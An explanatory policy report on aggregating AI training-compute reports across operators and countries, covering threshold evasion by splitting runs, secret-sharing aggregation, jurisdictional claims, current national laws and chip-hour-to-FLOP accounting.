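# Adding up AI compute reports across borders

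## Why one developer's compute has to be added up across borders

Making a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model starts as billions of numbers with no useful values, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly as it processes text, images or practice problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in that process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores with a decimal point. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

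Governments became interested in counting training compute because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, while the computing can be observed as it happens. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual argument that new abilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. A reporting threshold therefore requires developers to tell the authorities about any model that takes more than a set number of FLOP to train. The best-known threshold was 10^26 FLOP, in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

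A developer, the company that makes a model, often rents its chips from an operator, a company that runs data centers or a cloud service. Most developers at the frontier do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An operator bills for use, so it knows which chips a developer used, how many, and for how many hours. It could put those facts into a compute report, a statement of how much computing one developer used at the operator's sites in a set period. But it has no such records of what the same developer rented from a competitor, and the host state, the country where a data center stands, does not see usage records in other countries.

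So perhaps only the developer knows its total computing across all operators and countries. A government could ask the developer for that total, and the 2023 order did ask American developers to report their own large training runs. But Heim and colleagues thought self-reports might not be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results, and wanted operators' records as a check. Checking a total requires records from every operator involved, and those records may be held in several countries under different laws.

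As of December 2026, no government is known to run a system that adds up such reports across borders, and no published design covers every part of one. Some parts come from proposals about AI, including the one by Heim and colleagues. Others have to come from tax cooperation, bank supervision, official statistics and arms control, where governments already pool figures they would rather not show each other.

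### How divided work stays under a threshold

Banks have to report large transactions, so some customers split a large transaction into several smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues saw that AI developers could do something similar. A developer could train a model partly with one operator, continue with a second and finish with a third. Each operator would file an honest report, but every report would be below the reporting threshold.

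Heim and colleagues considered it fairly easy to add up a customer's compute within one operator, since the company can look across its own data centers. Doing so across several operators is hard because each holds only its own customer data, that data is commercially sensitive, and competitors who share customer information may run into antitrust law. Heim and colleagues called for a technical framework that would let operators exchange the information privately, but they did not design one. As a partial remedy, they suggested recording the speed of the computing as well as the amount. If a customer rents a cluster big enough to cross the threshold in three months but leaves after one, the cluster's size still gives an investigator a reason to look, though it doesn't reveal the customer's total compute.

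They also gave a reason to worry less. Suppose the government sets the threshold slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last. A developer who wants to stay under the threshold everywhere must then split the work among more than ten operators. Few operators could supply even one such share in 2024, so finding more than ten, and making the pieces work together undetected, looked very difficult.

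The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the factor of ten. The number of operators a developer needs is roughly the size of the run divided by the threshold, so a run at ten times the threshold needs more than ten operators, while one at 1.2 times needs only two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the growth in compute for the most notable models at 4.1 times per year since 2010. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and some developers will presumably want models only slightly above the threshold in the meantime.

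The supply of operators has changed too. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of their full speed. (At the chip's rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the same assumptions give closer to 38,000, so their figure is a rough guide.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as multiples of one H100. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This high concentration supports the point that there are few large operators, but it still leaves about 5 million H100-equivalents in other hands, enough for about eighty simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Much of that capacity isn't for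 rent to outside developers. Still, "more than ten operators" is a weaker barrier at that threshold than it was in 2024.

A developer's computing can also end up scattered across many operators for ordinary business reasons. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic rushing to buy capacity from SpaceX, Google and others because demand for its products had exceeded its supply. This leaves the same gap in the reports as deliberate evasion would.

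### Where the data centers stand

If every large data center were in the United States, an American agency could collect all the reports and add them up, and most of the world's AI compute is in fact there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent.

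The biggest sites are American as well. In the late-November 2026 list from Epoch AI, the five largest known AI data centers by compute are these:

| Site | State | Owner | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
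| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |

OpenAI uses the Abilene site and Anthropic uses the one at New Carlisle, but other companies operate them. At Colossus 2 and Prometheus, the developer is also the operator, so no independent operator can check the developer's claims. The sizes of these sites also show how much the field has grown since 2024. By Heim and colleagues' ratio, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in under four days. A threshold meant to catch only the frontier would now have to be much higher, but dividing compute would pose the same problem at the higher threshold.

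These lists overrepresent compute that is easy to observe. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that its database covered 44 percent of global AI compute, and most of the sites in it are American. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

AI compute outside the United States and China is a small share of the total, but it is spread across many countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford finding that 32 countries host data centers fit for advanced AI development. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 percent of AI compute by the end of the decade. It also counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South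 Korea, Canada and Brazil, though some of that capacity will never run. For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's November list total 15.7 gigawatts.

Norway shows how plans can change and how many companies can stand between a building and the developer using it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a planned 230-megawatt site at Narvik that would hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI never reached an agreement with the site's builder, the London firm Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity instead, with more than 30,000 chips starting in 2027. OpenAI then told ITPro, for its article *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that it would get computing in Norway through Microsoft, "just as we already do in other parts of the world." So a British firm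 owns the site, an American firm rents it, and a second American firm plans to use it. Nscale's invoices would presumably name Microsoft, so a Norwegian official who asked Nscale for its customers might never find out about OpenAI.

In the United Arab Emirates, the operator is a local technology group, G42. It plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE inside a five-gigawatt campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and OpenAI is the developer behind the Stargate name. The two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts are finished and commissioning is starting, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Plans for the rest are less certain. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cited a Reuters report that planners were redesigning the campus as a network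 of smaller, hardened sites after Iranian attacks on the Gulf, though Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the change. Splitting up the campus would mean reading more meters, but they would all be in the same country.

Anthropic's case is nearly the reverse, with many operators but sites mostly in one country. Besides New Carlisle, Anthropic (2025) announced sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported a six-year rental from Nscale in West Virginia. The chips and the developer there are American, but the operator's home state, the country where it has its seat, is Britain. Anthropic has also looked abroad. The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026) reported eight openings for computing staff in Australia and Japan, though job openings don't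 show that a data center is operating there.

Chinese developers can also use compute abroad. US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud services outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, as Epoch AI noted in April 2026. The Chinese government could therefore have the same trouble as the US government in seeing how much compute its own developers use.

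### Which work crosses the border

"Training" covers several kinds of work, and some are easier to spread across borders than others. The first and usually best-known stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Tens of thousands of chips work on one set of numbers and must constantly send each other corrections. Heim and colleagues listed the signs of such a run that an operator would see: steady heavy use of the chips, regular traffic among the servers, and little communication with the outside world. The constant exchange favors a single site, or a few with very fast links between them, because putting an ocean between the chips would slow the whole run.

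Later stages of training need less communication between sites. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. The copies can run in another country because they only need to send back text and scores and occasionally receive an updated model. Data generation needs even less communication, since an existing model writes practice material for its successor and the developer can transfer the finished files at any time. Deployment, which means running the model to answer users, benefits from being near those users. It adds to training compute only if the developer uses the output to train a model.

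Public sources show only that developers rent compute across borders. OpenAI says it already uses Microsoft's data centers outside the United States, but it did not say what it runs there, and it did not specify the stage of work in its statement about Norway either. No public source establishes that a leading American developer has pretrained a frontier model abroad, or how much data generation and later training happens there.

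Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a 100-megawatt data center large but no longer big enough for frontier training. The first Emirati phase is 200 megawatts, compared with 824 at Abilene and 1,246 at Colossus 2. It seems more likely that foreign sites now do more loosely coupled work while the biggest pretraining runs stay in the United States. This is a guess based on the sites' size, and a finished gigawatt cluster in the Gulf would weaken it.

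The operators may not know what the chips were used for either. Billing data shows how many chips a customer had and for how long, but it can't by itself distinguish a pretraining run from a month of data generation. In research settings, software that classifies workloads by their technical traces has reached 95 percent accuracy at telling AI architectures apart. Heim and colleagues warned that real data centers are messier, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator. A compute report is therefore likely to give the customer's total use, which is an upper limit on the compute used for any one model.

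### A three-country example

The following example is invented and uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. One unit is 10^25 FLOP, and the reporting threshold is 10 units, or 10^26 FLOP.

A US developer uses 4 units in the United States, 3 in Norway and 5 in the United Arab Emirates during one reporting period. One US company operates the first two sites, and an Emirati company operates the third. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, the three amounts correspond to about 24,000, 18,000 and 30,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, which is small compared with the sites listed above.

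No site reaches the threshold of 10 units. The American operator's two sites add up to only 7, and the Emirati operator has 5. Each host state, looking only at its own territory, sees 4, 3 or 5. The total is 12 units, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Splitting the run between two operators was enough to hide it because it was only slightly above the threshold.

Everyone could send their figures to one office, but the Emirati operator may not want an American agency to know how busy its site is, and the Norwegian and Emirati governments may feel the same about sites on their soil. A method from cryptography solves part of this problem by letting several parties learn a sum without showing each other the numbers in it.

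### Adding the reports without showing them

The method is called secret sharing. *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), explains it with three organizations that want to know their average spending. Each organization splits its figure into three pieces that add up to it, keeps one and gives the rest to the other organizations. Each then adds up the pieces it holds, and the sum of the three results is the total. The ICO notes that its version is simplified and that a real one needs further calculation to stop the pieces from revealing information about the original figures. For example, if all the pieces are positive and one of them is £5,000, the original figure was at least £5,000.

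Clock arithmetic solves that problem. The operators work modulo 100, which means they keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 104 becomes 4. To split the American figure of 4, the operator picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 61 and 27, and then chooses a third, 16, so that all three add up to 104. These three numbers are called data shares. The operators split the figures for Norway and the Emirates the same way. They then send one share of each report to each of three holders, which might be one agency per country.

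| Report | Holder A | Holder B | Holder C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 4 | 61 | 27 | 16 | 104 | 4 |
| Norway: 3 | 45 | 70 | 88 | 203 | 3 |
| UAE: 5 | 12 | 39 | 54 | 105 | 5 |
| Each holder's sum | 118 → 18 | 136 → 36 | 158 → 58 | 112 | 12 |

Each holder adds its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums, 18, 36 and 58, add to 112, and the last two digits, 12, are the true total. Holder A has seen only 61, 45 and 12, which are random numbers. Even if A and B combine their shares of the American report, 61 and 27, the third share could be anything from 0 to 99, and so could the original figure. Recovering it takes all three shares. The total has to stay below 100, or it would wrap around and come out too small, so a real system would use a far larger modulus.

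Two problems remain whatever modulus is chosen. First, if an operator enters 2 instead of 5, the total will be wrong but look no different from a correct one. The ICO makes the same point about hidden inputs in general and advises checking them separately. Second, the total can reveal an operator's figure. If an American agency already knows the 4 and the 3 from the US operator, it can subtract them from the total of 12 to learn the Emirati 5. If the scheme announced only that the total was above 10, the agency would learn only that the third figure was more than 3.

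Governments may also want a say in when anyone can open the result, which they can get by splitting the decryption key. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, which is itself a number, can read it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide such a number so that any two of three holders can recover it. For example, if the key is 7 and a second number, chosen at random, is 30, the three holders get 7 plus one, two and three times 30, so their key shares are 37, 67 and 97. The first two holders can subtract 37 from 67 to get 30, then subtract 30 from 37 to get 7. One holder alone can't work out the key, because with arithmetic modulo 101 every possible key fits its share equally well. Real systems use much larger numbers, and they can have each holder perform part of the decryption with its own share, so that nobody ever assembles the whole key. The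 rule about who must cooperate is called the access structure. "Any two of three" lets two governments open the total against the wishes of the third, while "all three" lets any one of them prevent it from being opened.

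## Which governments can demand a compute report today

A government needs a legal basis to demand records from a company, and for a data center abroad, that basis must extend beyond its own border. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two principles of international law that matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad.

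Together these principles give a government four possible grounds for demanding a compute report:

- The data center stands on its territory.
- The operator has its seat there.
- The developer has its seat there.
- The developer offers the model to customers there.

In the three-country example, Norway has grounds to demand a report on the 3 units computed on its soil. The United Arab Emirates has two grounds for demanding a report on its 5 units, as the host state and as the operator's home state. The United States has grounds to demand a report on 4 units as the host state, 7 as the operator's home state and all 12 as the developer's home state. Any country where the developer sells the model could also make a report on all 12 units a condition of selling there.

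### How far a claim through the operator reaches

Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how much of the world's computing a government could reach through the operator's nationality. Using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024, they listed 775 existing and planned data center projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. Most projects don't publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of capacity.

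US companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the US share of the value was 56 percent. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, probably an underestimate because China publishes little. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for just 11 percent. A country may therefore pay for a data center within its borders while a foreign government has authority over the company running it.

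To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues started from Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. They added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, for a possible American reach of about 76 percent of the world's computing.

That figure could easily be off by ten points. The researchers found no operator for 36 percent of the foreign value. If US companies run about 75 percent of those projects, as they do of the identified ones, the total rises to almost 89 percent. The Synergy estimate is also for large data centers in general, not AI compute specifically. Epoch AI puts 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China. If US companies operate none of the compute in China and 56 percent of the compute in other countries, the US government could demand reports on about 82 percent.

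These percentages all measure claims, which Richardson and colleagues distinguish from control. Whether a government gets the records depends on its power to enforce the demand, its agreements with other states and the company's cooperation. Norway and the United States could both ask an operator for the same record, and one might forbid it to answer the other. The researchers expect the United States would have to negotiate with host countries, as it has over the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators demand data from US providers wherever they store it.

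Some of those negotiations would be difficult. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission objected even to President Biden's executive order, arguing that it would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. A demand for usage records from data centers in France would presumably meet stronger opposition.

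### Laws that put the duty on the developer

Lawmakers have so far avoided most of this trouble by asking the developer instead of the operator. Four laws with compute thresholds stand out as of December 2026:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Threshold | Compute figure required? | Does training abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company offering the model in the EU | European Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
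| California SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations | No | Yes, the definition has no location test |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 10^26 operations | Not in the statute, but the office may ask for more | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI company | Ministry of Science and ICT | 10^26 FLOP | Apparently not | Yes, if it affects Korean users or the Korean market |

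Only the European law clearly requires a number. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), such a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the company can show otherwise. The Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. If the company doesn't report a model and the Commission learns of it another way, the Commission can put it in the same category itself.

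The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the details. Because developers allocate their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins and to keep checking it afterward. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company estimated it. The company may use any method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

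The EU duty depends on where the company offers the model, not on where the chips are. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Under the annex reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, that documentation includes the computing used for training and the training time.

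The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's AI Office can request these documents, and that national authorities in the EU can ask the office to do so on their behalf. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Governments outside the EU have no automatic right to see the figure. They may still learn something from the list of "systemic risk" models that the Commission must publish, since a model on it will usually have passed 10^25 FLOP. Each notification covers only one model, and none includes the computing that developers used on discarded experiments. The Commission therefore receives a narrower measure than the total a cross-border scheme would produce.

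California and New York use compute to decide which companies have to report, but the reports cover other subjects. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that number. With each new model, the developer has to publish facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It also has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must normally send the office a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

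None of these filings has to contain a compute figure. An official who knows that the law covers a model can infer that it took more than 10^26 operations, but can't tell whether it took slightly more or a hundred times as many. The threshold may also change. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

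New York's law has the same threshold but gives officials more discretion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, along with anything else the new office requires. The office may also consider further reporting rules.

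New York could therefore probably start asking for training compute by regulation, without a new statute. It is less clear whether the state could also ask for a breakdown by country. The law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a company that sells access to its model there would have trouble arguing that the law doesn't apply because the model was trained in Norway.

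South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems above a compute threshold, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria. The Act doesn't appear to require companies to report the compute figure itself. Under Article 4, the Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and larger foreign companies have to appoint an agent in the country.

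### US federal policy and China

The US government came close to having a federal compute report. Bernabei and colleagues describe how President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 placed a reporting duty on developers. It also told cloud companies to check who their customers were, so that officials could see whether foreigners were using American data centers to train AI models.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry this out. The first, in January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The second, in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither proposal is known to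 have become a final rule. Of all these policies, the cloud proposal came closest to requiring a report from the operator, but it would have missed the American developer in the three-country example because it covered only foreign customers.

Federal policy now relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argued that the result amounts to one. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies report compute figures under it.

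Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed safety commitments after meeting President Trump in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that they promised internal controls and independent audits, but that no means of enforcement was announced. It does not mention compute reports. Congress was at an impasse over legislation at the time.

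China regulates AI mainly according to the service a company offers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of publicly available services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. China has no publicly known requirement to report training above a compute threshold, though an unpublished one is possible.

The Chinese government could probably still get figures from particular companies. Richardson and colleagues note that both China and the United States have laws requiring their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. But officials have to know which companies to ask, whereas a standing duty to report would also produce figures from companies they hadn't thought of.

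### Who would learn about all 12 units

Suppose all 12 units in the three-country example went into one model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. The European Commission would then be entitled to the total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although none of the computing took place in an EU country. The developer's notification wouldn't have to break down the total by country (4 units in the United States, 3 in Norway and 5 in the Emirates).

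The US government has the strongest claims in the example, but no known standing rule that would give it the figure. California could infer that the developer had passed 10 units. From January, New York could infer the same if the company is large enough and the model has a link to the state, and South Korea might be able to if the developer has users there. Norway and the Emirates aren't known to require reports of customers' training compute, so they would learn nothing automatically, even about computing on their own territory.

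If the developer stayed out of the European market, for example by training a model only for its own research, no authority would be sure to receive the total. The Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running a process essential to a service for customers, but this doesn't cover everything a company might do with a model abroad.

With the EU's 30 percent margin of error, an honest estimate could put the 12 units as low as about 9.2. This makes no practical difference in the EU, where the threshold is 1 unit. But a government with a threshold of 10 units could not rely on the same estimate, because the reported figure would be below the threshold and the true figure above it.

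The Commission and California also differ on what counts. The Commission includes the computing that a developer uses to generate private practice data for a model. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications," but not data generation. If the 5 Emirati units were used to generate practice data, the developer would report 12 units to the Commission but might argue that it had used only 7 under California law, in which case SB 53 wouldn't apply to the model.

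### Whether a duty on the developer is enough

If a developer is honest and sells in Europe, the existing duty already removes most of the need to add up reports across borders. The developer is the one party that should know its total compute, and it can report that total without any operator showing its records to a competitor or a foreign government. The duty also covers companies that run their own data centers, as at Colossus 2, where an operator's report would add little.

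A dishonest developer could leave out the Emirati site and report 7 units. In the EU, the figure would be wrong, but the model would stay in the same category because 7 units is still seven times the threshold. Under a threshold of 10 units, the same omission would take the developer out of the law's scope. Self-reporting is therefore weakest when the threshold is close to the size of the run, which is also when splitting the work among operators is easiest.

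Fines deter false reports only if someone might detect that the reports are false. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research center, discusses the difficulty of verifying both the training runs that companies declare and those they don't.

Operators' reports could help with both, but to different degrees. In the simplest case, the American operator reports 7 units and the Emirati operator 5, and their sum of 12 shows that a declared total of 7 is incomplete. But developers also use rented chips to serve customers. If this developer spent another 30 units answering users' questions, the operators would report 42 in all, and a training figure of 7 would fit that total as well as 12 would. To catch the omission, an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing, or at least have the developer's breakdown to compare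 with the operators' records of cluster sizes and dates.

The operators' total is more useful for showing that a company stayed under a threshold than for showing that it exceeded one. If a developer used fewer than 10 units for everything, it can't have trained a model with more than 10, provided that every operator reported and the run didn't extend into another period. This would help little with the leading developers, whose total use is far above any current threshold. The total would help more with companies that have never filed anything, because a large total for an unfamiliar company would give officials a reason to ask what it was training.

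Getting a complete set of operators' reports would be harder than getting a single report from the developer. With a new rule, the US government could require the American operator to report the 4 units at home and, if Norwegian law allowed, the 3 units in Norway. It has no such authority over the Emirati company that supplied the other 5.

The United States might have some leverage through the chips, since it could conceivably make usage reports a condition of an export license. Every AI project studied by Richardson and colleagues that had information about its graphics chips used American designs. But the researchers warn that export controls depend on continued American dominance of the chip supply chain, and buyers could eventually switch to substitutes. Without such a condition, the 5 units would reach an American agency only if the developer declared them or the Emirati side agreed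 to report them.

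## Counting each hour of computing once

Even if the Emirati side agrees to report its 5 units and every operator tells the truth, the three governments could still get the total wrong, for example if two of them report the same data center. Before adding up the reports, they have to agree on the period each report covers, which companies count as one developer, which model or project the work belongs to, which activities count, and what unit to use.

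Adding up the reports assumes that they are truthful. That is a large assumption, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing compute rules have no independent technical way to check the figures.

### What a report has to cover

If the developer's 12 units come from one 90-day run that starts halfway through a quarter, two quarterly reports might show 6 units each, both below the threshold of 10. Officials would catch the run if they kept a rolling total, adding up the last twelve months of computing every month. That total would also include unrelated work, unless each report names the project.

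Splitting computing among legal entities can also hide a developer's total use. The American developer could rent the Norwegian chips through a subsidiary and the Emirati chips through a joint venture, so that no single company used more than 5 units. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, address this by treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They leave looser collaborations, such as crowdsourced training, to more detailed standards.

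Some computing could reasonably be counted as either of two companies'. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that counts as OpenAI's compute. Its high estimate puts this work at about 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. Governments could adopt either rule, but if the two companies follow different ones, the same computing will appear in both totals or in neither.

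Adding up figures for separate models can also count the same computing twice. Suppose a developer uses 9 units on a base model and then 2 more on each of two versions of it. Each version took 11 units, which adds up to 22, but the developer used only 13. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models because such versions are often so similar.

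Which activities are counted can change the total even more. The European Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private practice samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. But it leaves out safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model whose output helps to train a new one.

Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole. They point to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. They read the Commission's draft guidelines as counting the computing used to train parent models, but the final version doesn't count it. A developer could therefore use 9 units of computing to train a parent model in one country and 2 to train its successor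 in another, and report only the 2 plus the computing that generated the training data.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes counting all the compute that goes into a model's development and deployment. This is the easiest rule for operators because they wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing, but serving customers could then make up much of the total. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer list each activity separately, with its purpose and the calculation behind its compute figure. Governments could then add up only the activities their own laws cover, but the list would also show them how the developer divides its work.

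### From chip-hours to FLOP

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call it the industry's standard billing metric, so operators already have the figure. The European Commission gives a formula for turning it into FLOP:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose the Norwegian site has two types of Nvidia chip, the H100 and the older A100, and the developer rents 6,000 of each for 90 days. With the speeds and the 50 percent utilization from the Commission's own examples, the calculation looks like this:

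| | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Chip-hours in 90 days | 12.96 million | 12.96 million |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 989 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Utilization | 50% | 50% |
| Compute | 2.31 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.70 × 10^25 FLOP |

The sum is 3.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Norway's 3 units. The H100s do more than three times as much computing per chip-hour, so a total in plain chip-hours would mean little.

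The Commission also lets developers use the average speed of all the chips, weighted by the number of each type. That gives the same answer here because all the chips ran for the full 90 days. If the H100s had stopped after 45 days, the correct figure would be 1.85 units, but multiplying the average speed by the average time would give 2.26. To avoid this error, the Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately whenever the number of chips changes.

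Even the number of chips depends on what counts as one chip. When Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting each of the two pieces of silicon inside a package separately. Epoch AI counts packages, so it puts the same shipments at 3 million. An operator that multiplied the larger number by the speed of a whole package would double its total.

### How utilization can move a total across a limit

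Bills don't show how much of the chips' capacity was used. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about 50 percent.

If the 12 units in the three-country example were calculated assuming 50 percent, the same chip-hours come to 9.6 units at 40 percent, just under the threshold, and 21.6 at 90 percent. The governments could agree on one figure for everyone. A high figure would be cautious, because if the total stays under the limit at 90 percent, the true amount almost certainly does too. But it would also make many developers who had obeyed the limit appear to have broken it.

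Repeated operations also complicate the count, because chips often redo calculations during training when storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission doesn't require developers to count these repeats, but Casper and colleagues would include them. Engineers have a separate utilization figure for each method, so governments have to specify which figure to use in the formula.

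Baker and colleagues also describe a check that works in the other direction. An inspector estimates how many chip-hours a developer's declared operations should have needed and compares that with the metered hours. Suppose an honest run took 10 million chip-hours at 50 percent utilization. An inspector who assumed 60 percent would expect only 8.3 million, and the other 1.7 million would look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilization on what developers can achieve in practice and helping less efficient developers reach it.

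### Putting different chips on one scale

The leading developers use several makes of chip. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been linked to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that neither discloses how much of its computing runs on each. Two recent proposals handle the conversion differently.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which a computer stores in 16 binary digits. By that measure, an A100 equals about 0.30 of an H100. The Norwegian site then has a capacity of about 7,820 H100-equivalents and supplied 16.9 million H100-equivalent hours.

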